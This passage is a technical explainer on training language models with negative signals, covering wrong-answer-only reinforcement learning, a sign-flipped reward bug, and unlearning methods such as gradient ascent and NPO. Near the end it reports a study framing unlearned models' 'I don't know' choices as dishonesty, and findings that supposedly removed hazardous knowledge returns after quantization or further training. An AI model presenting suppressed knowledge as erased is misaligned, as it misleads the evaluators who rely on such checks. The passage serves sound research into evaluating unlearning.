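On MATH, training on wrong answers alone came within a point of PPO and GRPO on a single attempt and lost nothing at 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone lost 5.7 points at 256 attempts, because the model concentrated on the solutions it had already found. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell quickly on test problems. Entropy fell more slowly under PPO and GRPO, and stayed close to its starting level with wrong answers alone. The AIME results show a similar pattern but are less precise, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

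Training Qwen3-4B in its ordinary mode on wrong answers alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and the 94.5% that the model reaches with extended thinking. Training on right answers alone didn't help this model.

In the last row of the table, right answers have a tenth of their usual weight. They then carry 9% of the total weight if half of the answers are right, and 23% if three quarters are. Both shares are close to the 10 to 20% at which TOPR, the method with capped ratios for old samples, did best.

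Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, but not when they included right answers at low weight. The wrong-only loss, like the loss in Pei and colleagues' collapsed self-distillation run, has no KL penalty and no term that directly raises the probability of an answer. All of Zhu and colleagues' experiments used Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, so the probability removed from wrong answers had good alternatives to move to.

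### When penalties hold back right answers

Deng and colleagues measured the average change in the log-likelihood of right answers after a single GRPO update, resetting the model for each question. They used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and questions for which eight samples included both right and wrong answers. On some questions the likelihood of the right answers barely rose, and for DeepSeek-1.5B it fell on a significant share of questions. DPO has a similar problem, but here the answers were freshly sampled from the model. Setting all negative advantages to zero made the gains much larger, often several times as large.

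Removing the penalties is a poor remedy, however. Without them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for full GRPO. For some questions, the right answers even gained less likelihood without the penalties than with them. Deng and colleagues' term, lazy likelihood displacement, also covers right answers whose likelihood rises only slightly, which isn't necessarily harmful.

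The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30 (there are nine). A wrong answer listed all the primes correctly, but left out 29 in the final step and answered eight. GRPO penalises every token in that answer equally, including the correct list.

Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR, reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong answers when penalising them would also make right answers less likely. An update on one token affects another more strongly when the model's hidden vectors and prediction errors at the two positions are similar. For each token in a wrong answer, NTHR multiplies these two similarities and adds up the products over all tokens in the right answers. Tokens whose total exceeds a threshold get a smaller penalty or none. The threshold depends on how much training on each right answer raises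 the probability of the others. In the example about primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

With no penalty on these tokens, the likelihood of correct answers consistently rose more than under plain GRPO. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only a little. The benefit for accuracy is less certain. NTHR raised the average over five benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons, but the gains came mostly from AIME 2024 and AMC, which have 30 and 40 problems. On the three larger benchmarks, NTHR scored about 0.1 points lower than GRPO on average.

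### Bad answers that give no signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. The rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero, and so are the loss and its gradient. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 answers per question. Nearly 45% of the groups were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35% were at the end.

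LENS penalises wrong answers according to the model's confidence in them. It treats p / D as the probability that an answer is right, where p is the model's probability for the answer and D depends on the difficulty of the question. Fitting this to the observed results by maximum likelihood gives a loss of -log(1 - p / D) on a wrong answer. The multiplier for this loss is p / (D - p), and with D = 1 the loss is the unlikelihood loss. LENS replaces p in the multiplier with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, divides the multiplier by the group size, and uses the result as a negative reward.

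GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which can give wrong answers a positive advantage. For example, a group might contain only four wrong answers, with geometric means of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. In an all-wrong group, D is twice the largest geometric mean, here 1.8, so the rewards are about -0.25, -0.20, -0.20 and -0.16. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of about -0.048, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.043. The last three answers have positive advantages and negative losses, so training makes them more likely. This moves probability from confident mistakes to less confident ones, which is a reasonable way to explore when the model has found no right answer. The effect is weak because LENS also multiplies the contribution of all-wrong groups by 0.25.

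LENS raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH, averaged over two runs, from 54.1% to 56.6% for the Llama model and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen2.5-3B. With 16 attempts, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.3% for Llama and from 82.7% to 84.4% for Qwen. The gains were larger on the harder problems, where all-wrong groups are more common.

Fresh sampling also gives little signal about bad outputs that have become rare. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* argues that this matters for a system that handles billions of queries, where even a one-in-a-million failure will occur. Its method, RePULSe, trains a second model to write low-reward outputs that the main model might still produce, then adds α × log p on those outputs to an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

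The term that RePULSe adds reverses the sign of the usual log-likelihood loss, so it has no lower bound. The second model aims to sample each output with probability proportional to p × exp(-β × reward). It therefore samples likely bad outputs more often than unlikely ones, but the total push against bad outputs doesn't weaken when they all become rare, so RePULSe deliberately gives up the protection that fresh sampling provides.

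In a toy test, DistilGPT2 (a small version of GPT-2) completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the total probability of a swear word exactly. PPO and REINFORCE reduced it quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward. RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs on two chat models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, although it made half as many updates to the main model. These runs used fairly strong KL penalties, which may have helped contain the unbounded term. With weaker penalties, training takes longer to converge, and the ordinary methods did much better than RePULSe when they had twice as many updates.

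### A reward with the wrong sign

A clipped loss can work perfectly and still train a model to do the opposite of what its developers want. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe such a run. They were using PPO to train a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. A reward model based on human choices supplied a score r, and the full reward included a KL penalty:

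R = r - β × log(p / p_ref)

A code refactor introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. This makes sense if the flip applied to the whole of R, because -R = -r + β × log(p / p_ref) rewards the model for moving away from ordinary language. A similar model trained with no KL penalty already wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". On this reading, the extra flip turned the KL term back into a penalty, so training maximised -r - β × log(p / p_ref). The model learned to write fluent English that people would rate lowest.

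Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if they were cheerful. With the sign reversed, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

The policy loss would not have revealed the reversed reward. In a GRPO group, reversing the rewards swaps which answers are treated as good and bad, so the losses at ratio 1 still average zero and the clipping limits stay the same. The reversed reward also rises during training, as a correct one would. Someone has to read the output to notice the problem, but the researchers slept through the run and found out only after it finished. They suggest letting any labeller who sees such text halt the training, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

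## Unlearning by gradient ascent, and negative preference optimization

In unlearning, developers deliberately reverse the sign of the loss, whereas the OpenAI team reversed the sign of its reward by accident. Suppose a company has to remove one person's data from a model trained on it, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may require. The clean solution is to train a new model on everything except that data, but this usually costs too much. Unlearning methods instead fine-tune the existing model to behave as the retrained one would. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the rest is called the retain set.

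The retrained model still gives the forget set a nonzero probability. If someone asks it where an unfamiliar author was born, it outputs a plausible city, which is sometimes right. A loss that keeps lowering the probability of the true answer will therefore push it below the retrained model's probability and continue to lower it.

### How TOFU measures forgetting

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, all generated by GPT-4. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because the authors are invented, a model can't have learned about them in pretraining, so researchers can compare a model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs with one fine-tuned without the forget set.

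Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retain set, real authors and world facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. The truth ratio is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, with each probability adjusted for length. A low p-value means the two models differ detectably. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

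That threshold is easier to pass when the forget set is small. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With the 40 questions about 2 authors, it takes a gap of about 0.30 to bring the p-value below 0.05, but with 300 questions a gap of 0.11 is enough. Success at forgetting 1% of TOFU is therefore fairly weak evidence.

High forget quality is also of little use if the model loses its utility. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) selects its settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and utility, which rules out settings that severely damage the model or barely make it forget.

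### The collapse under gradient ascent

Gradient ascent minimises the average of log p over the forget set. This loss is negative from the first step and has no lower bound. It starts fairly close to zero because fine-tuning has just made the answers likely. Increasing the log-loss is meant to undo the descent that taught the model the data, but nothing in the loss indicates when the model matches one retrained without the forget set.

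A common variant, GradDiff, adds ordinary log-loss on the retain set. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) writes it as

loss = -(log-loss on the forget set) + α × (log-loss on the retain set)

If the model learned both sets equally well and α is 1, the total starts near zero. The retain loss doesn't bound the total from below.

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over the forget set. With 10 authors to forget, this took only about 60 updates. Forget quality rose briefly but stayed below 0.05, then fell to a tiny fraction of its peak. Model utility quickly dropped to zero. The KL divergence from the initial model, measured on questions about the real world, grew rapidly, and the model then wrote gibberish. With 2 authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. Adding the retain loss didn't prevent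 the collapse, and the best time to stop followed no clear pattern across tasks.

Forget quality eventually falls because the test penalises any difference from the retrained model, including too much forgetting. A broken model's truth ratios are very different from those of a model never trained on text about the authors.

The molecule generators were trained with signed weights for two to three times as many updates as gradient ascent, at the same learning rate of 0.00001, yet they degraded less. A short run therefore doesn't prevent damage by itself. One difference is that the generators received new molecules in every round, while gradient ascent repeated the same 200 answers.

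### Why the parameters drift at a constant rate

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with a toy classifier that has a weight vector θ_k for each class k. The logit of class k for an input vector x is the inner product of θ_k and x. If l is the unwanted label and p is its probability, the gradient of log p with respect to θ_l is (1 - p)x.

Once p is close to zero, this gradient is almost x. Each step then subtracts ηx from θ_l, where η is the learning rate, so the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning, and look for a loss that slows it.

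### From DPO to NPO

A forget set supplies bad answers but no preferred ones. The NPO loss therefore keeps only the dispreferred half of the DPO loss:

-log σ(-β × log(p / p_ref)) = log(1 + q), where q = (p / p_ref)^β

Here p is the probability of the whole answer and p_ref its probability before unlearning. Multiplying by 2/β gives

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + q)

Since q is positive, the loss is always above zero, and it approaches zero as p approaches zero. When a developer switches from gradient ascent to NPO at β = 0.1, the logged loss starts at 13.9 instead of a negative number.

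When log p changes by a small amount, q changes by βq times that amount. The derivative of log(1 + q) with respect to log p is therefore βq / (1 + q), and the factor 2/β turns this into the gradient multiplier

m = 2q / (1 + q)

At the start, p equals p_ref, so q and m are both 1 and the first step is the same as under gradient ascent. The updates that lower p then gradually weaken.

| p / p_ref | m at β = 0.1 | m at β = 1 |
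|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.182 |
| 0.001 | 0.668 | 0.002 |
| 10^-12 | 0.119 | 2 × 10^-12 |

Even at β = 0.1, the push fades fairly quickly because it depends on the probability of the whole answer. If each token in a 40-token answer loses half its probability, the answer becomes about 10^12 times less likely, and the push falls to 12% of its initial strength. At β = 1, the push would practically stop long before the token probabilities had halved.

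As β approaches 0, q approaches 1 for any fixed p, so m approaches 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. The loss's lower bound stays at zero, but its starting value rises from 1.39 at β = 1 to 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 1,386 at β = 0.001.

The NPO loss is bounded below, since log(1 + q) goes to zero as q does. *TULIP* (2026) and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) both describe it this way. An appendix to *Unlearners Can Lie* mistakenly argues that the loss is as unbounded as gradient ascent because it behaves like -log p / β when p is small.

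### How much slower NPO diverges

We can compare the speeds of gradient ascent and NPO on one example. Let d be the total drop in log p since the start, with time scaled so that gradient ascent lowers log p by 1 per step. Under NPO, the drop per step is m = 2 / (1 + exp(βd)). If we treat training as continuous, then βd + exp(βd) - 1 = 2βt after t steps.

| Steps | Drop in log p, gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
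|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 9.9 |

NPO never stops either, but each tenfold increase in training eventually adds only a fixed amount, about 2.3 / β.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for binary logistic regression. They assume that the forget examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples, and that any two are nearly orthogonal. The examples' norms must lie between fixed limits, and the starting parameters must be bounded. For NPO, the learning rate must also be at most 1. Under these conditions, the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps for gradient ascent and logarithmically for NPO.

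The theorem measures distance by the change in logits on the forget examples, so it doesn't directly cover retained data, where the model loses utility. TOFU's answers also share many phrases, so they are unlikely to be nearly orthogonal.

A small synthetic experiment fills part of this gap. The team trained a simple classifier on 1,200 examples and tried to make it forget 200 of them. On the retained examples, gradient ascent kept moving further from the retrained model, with or without a retain loss. NPO with a retain loss moved away slowly and then levelled off, even though its learning rate was at least ten times that of gradient ascent.

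### NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues report each method's TOFU results from the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which in effect stops gradient ascent before it collapses. Gradient ascent still failed on all but the smallest forget set.

- **5% of the authors:** NPO passed 0.05 with and without a retain loss. Gradient ascent didn't pass with either version.
- **10%:** Only NPO with a retain loss combined meaningful forgetting with largely intact utility. Gradient ascent again stayed below 0.05 in both versions.
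- **50%:** NPO with a retain loss of weight 1 reached a forget quality of about 0.001, still well ahead of the other methods. With a weight of 5, forget quality rose above 0.05 and utility above 0.55.

With a weight of 12, NPO passed the same two thresholds when forgetting 90% of the data. For these larger forget sets, the team computed the truth ratio only on questions from the standard 10% forget set.

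The retain loss also improved forgetting. On the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 increased both utility and forget quality, while raising it from 2 to 5 increased utility further but lowered forget quality. The retain loss likely helps because the retrained model answers questions about unknown authors in fluent sentences with wrong details. The retain loss preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the details. Training a model to say "I don't know" instead often made it give that reply to common-sense questions too.

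Other studies confirmed that gradient ascent reduces model utility and found that NPO does too. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), gradient ascent quickly reduced utility when forgetting 5% or 10% of TOFU, with or without retained data, and replacing the ascent term with a different loss largely prevented this. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that NPO had the best forget quality of existing methods but reduced model utility by 17% on average across the three standard tasks.

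### Forgetting only the words that matter

NPO penalises every token in an answer, including those in phrases like "the author was born in". In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the damage NPO does to the model to this. In their run on the 5% task, NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11.

One experiment used ChatGPT to mark the words that carry the private information and applied negative preference optimization (NPO) only to those. Utility still fell by 74%. The log-loss on the unmarked words rose even though no term penalised them. Adding ordinary log-loss on these words to the training objective slowed the decline in utility.

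Their final method, TPO, also replaces the NPO term with

(2/β) × log(1 + exp(-β × average drop in the unwanted tokens' logits))

This loss can't go below zero either. It acts directly only on the unwanted tokens' logits. If only one logit falls, softmax scales up all the other probabilities by the same factor, so there is no squeezing. As that logit keeps falling, the probabilities approach the target distribution of targeted negative training. However, lowering every logit equally also reduces the loss, without changing any probability. The added log-loss on the unmarked words doesn't prevent this, since it depends only on probabilities.

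On the 10% task, TPO had the highest forget quality of the methods tested and kept 70% utility. The results are less clear on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' scores for answers about the forgotten and retained material. Every unlearning method in it uses a retain loss. SimNPO is a variant of NPO without a reference model.

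| Model | News, forgotten | News, retained | Books, forgotten | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Retrained | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 53.0 | 45.8 | 1.6 | 52.7 |
| TPO | 54.7 | 43.7 | 3.0 | 40.2 |

No method closely matched the retrained model. On News, the three methods that preserved most of the knowledge meant to be retained also preserved much of the knowledge they were meant to remove. On Books, all four scored far below the retrained model on the forgotten material. Without the retain loss, gradient ascent and NPO both scored zero on retained knowledge in both tasks, so the lower bound on NPO's loss made no visible difference there.

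### SimNPO and the benchmark rankings

*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) introduced SimNPO to remove what it calls a reference model bias in NPO. With no added margin, the SimNPO loss is (2/β) × log(1 + g^β), where g is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Like the NPO loss, it has a floor at zero. NPO starts with the same gradient multiplier for every answer, whatever the answer's initial probability, while SimNPO starts with a smaller multiplier for answers that were already unlikely. At β = 3.5, a typical setting, the part of SimNPO's multiplier that shrinks with g is 0.82 for g = 0.9 and 0.16 for g = 0.5. The full multiplier also divides by the answer's length.

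*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU and gave each 27 tuning trials. The table shows four of these methods. RMU minimises the squared distance between the model's internal activations on the forget set and a random vector, so its loss has a lower bound that the model can reach.

| Model | Utility | Forgetting | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
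| Retrained | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

NPO preserved utility almost completely, but it ranks low because the overall score is a harmonic mean and its privacy score is only 0.06. The privacy tests check whether a text can be identified as training data. A text that has become unusually improbable is easier to identify, so methods that forget more than the retrained model does, GradDiff most of all, score lower on privacy.

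Dorna and colleagues didn't use the privacy tests for tuning, and they warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that SimNPO sharply reduced utility even with a retain loss, because nothing in SimNPO keeps the model near its starting point. Results for the same loss vary this much because they also depend on the forget set, the weight on retained data and the length of training. A lower bound on the loss and a gradient that shrinks as the model forgets make good settings easier to find, but they don't guarantee them.

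### Broken models that seem to admit ignorance

*Unlearners Can Lie* tested models trained to unlearn hazardous biology from WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and the column after MMLU shows the number of correct answers to general-knowledge questions.

| Model | MMLU | Correct answers | Followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
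| Original | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| GradDiff | 42.6 | 53 | 0.0% |
| NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0.0% |
| SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| RMU | 57.5 | 1,597 | 98.4% |

Two further variants of gradient ascent and NPO also got exactly 53 answers right, so 53 may be the score for unusable output. The team downloaded most of these models ready-made, and other training settings might have done less harm. On a second model, SimNPO got 39 answers right, compared with 505 for GradDiff and 519 for NPO.

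After NPO, the damaged models often chose "I don't know" on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten topic, apparently because of its position in the list. When the researchers added it as option E, the second model chose it 71.0% of the time, and when they replaced its text with "I like the weather in California", the model still chose option E 71.1% of the time. On Zephyr, shuffling the options reduced the rate to 19.2% for "I don't know" and 17.7% for the irrelevant sentence, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. On open questions, the second model refused to answer only 0.2% of the time after NPO.

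The paper treats this as a failure of honesty, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned to avoid the letters of the real options. Its first-token probability had concentrated on very few tokens, some rare or irrelevant, which resembles the squeezing effect.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

Before unlearning, the second model answered 71.1% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. After NPO it answered 27.7% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that can no longer answer any question would score about the same, so low accuracy or low probability on the forget set is evidence of successful forgetting only if the model still works on other tasks.

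Even then, probability is an imperfect sign. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on TOFU's forget set in various formats and 30 on similar data without those facts. In 82% of random pairs with one model of each kind, the true answer had a higher probability under the model trained on the facts. Comparing truth ratios identified that model in 95% of pairs, and comparing extraction strength, which measures how easily a model can be made to reproduce a text, did so in 92%. Extraction strength was the most reliable measure overall because it also held up better under later changes to the model.

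Rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits sometimes restores knowledge that an earlier test had counted as gone, even though rounding adds no information. Paraphrasing the questions can also raise scores tenfold. In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied models that take images and found that gradient ascent and NPO removed knowledge more thoroughly for questions with a picture than for the same questions in text alone.

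These results are consistent with the objectives of gradient ascent and NPO, which only make particular answers improbable in particular contexts. Training can achieve this by suppressing the output while leaving the information in the weights, and neither loss penalizes leaving it there.

Further training is a harder test of unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten questions and found that some recovered more of the knowledge than others when trained further. *Simplicity Prevails* reports that SimNPO resists relearning better than NPO.

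Relearning tests need a control, though, because a model retrained without the forget set will also learn that data when trained on it. Dorna and colleagues therefore compare how fast the unlearned and retrained models improve, and many unlearned models improve faster. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It shows that fine-tuning on harmless data with no overlap with the target can bring forgotten content back, so the information must still have been in the weights.
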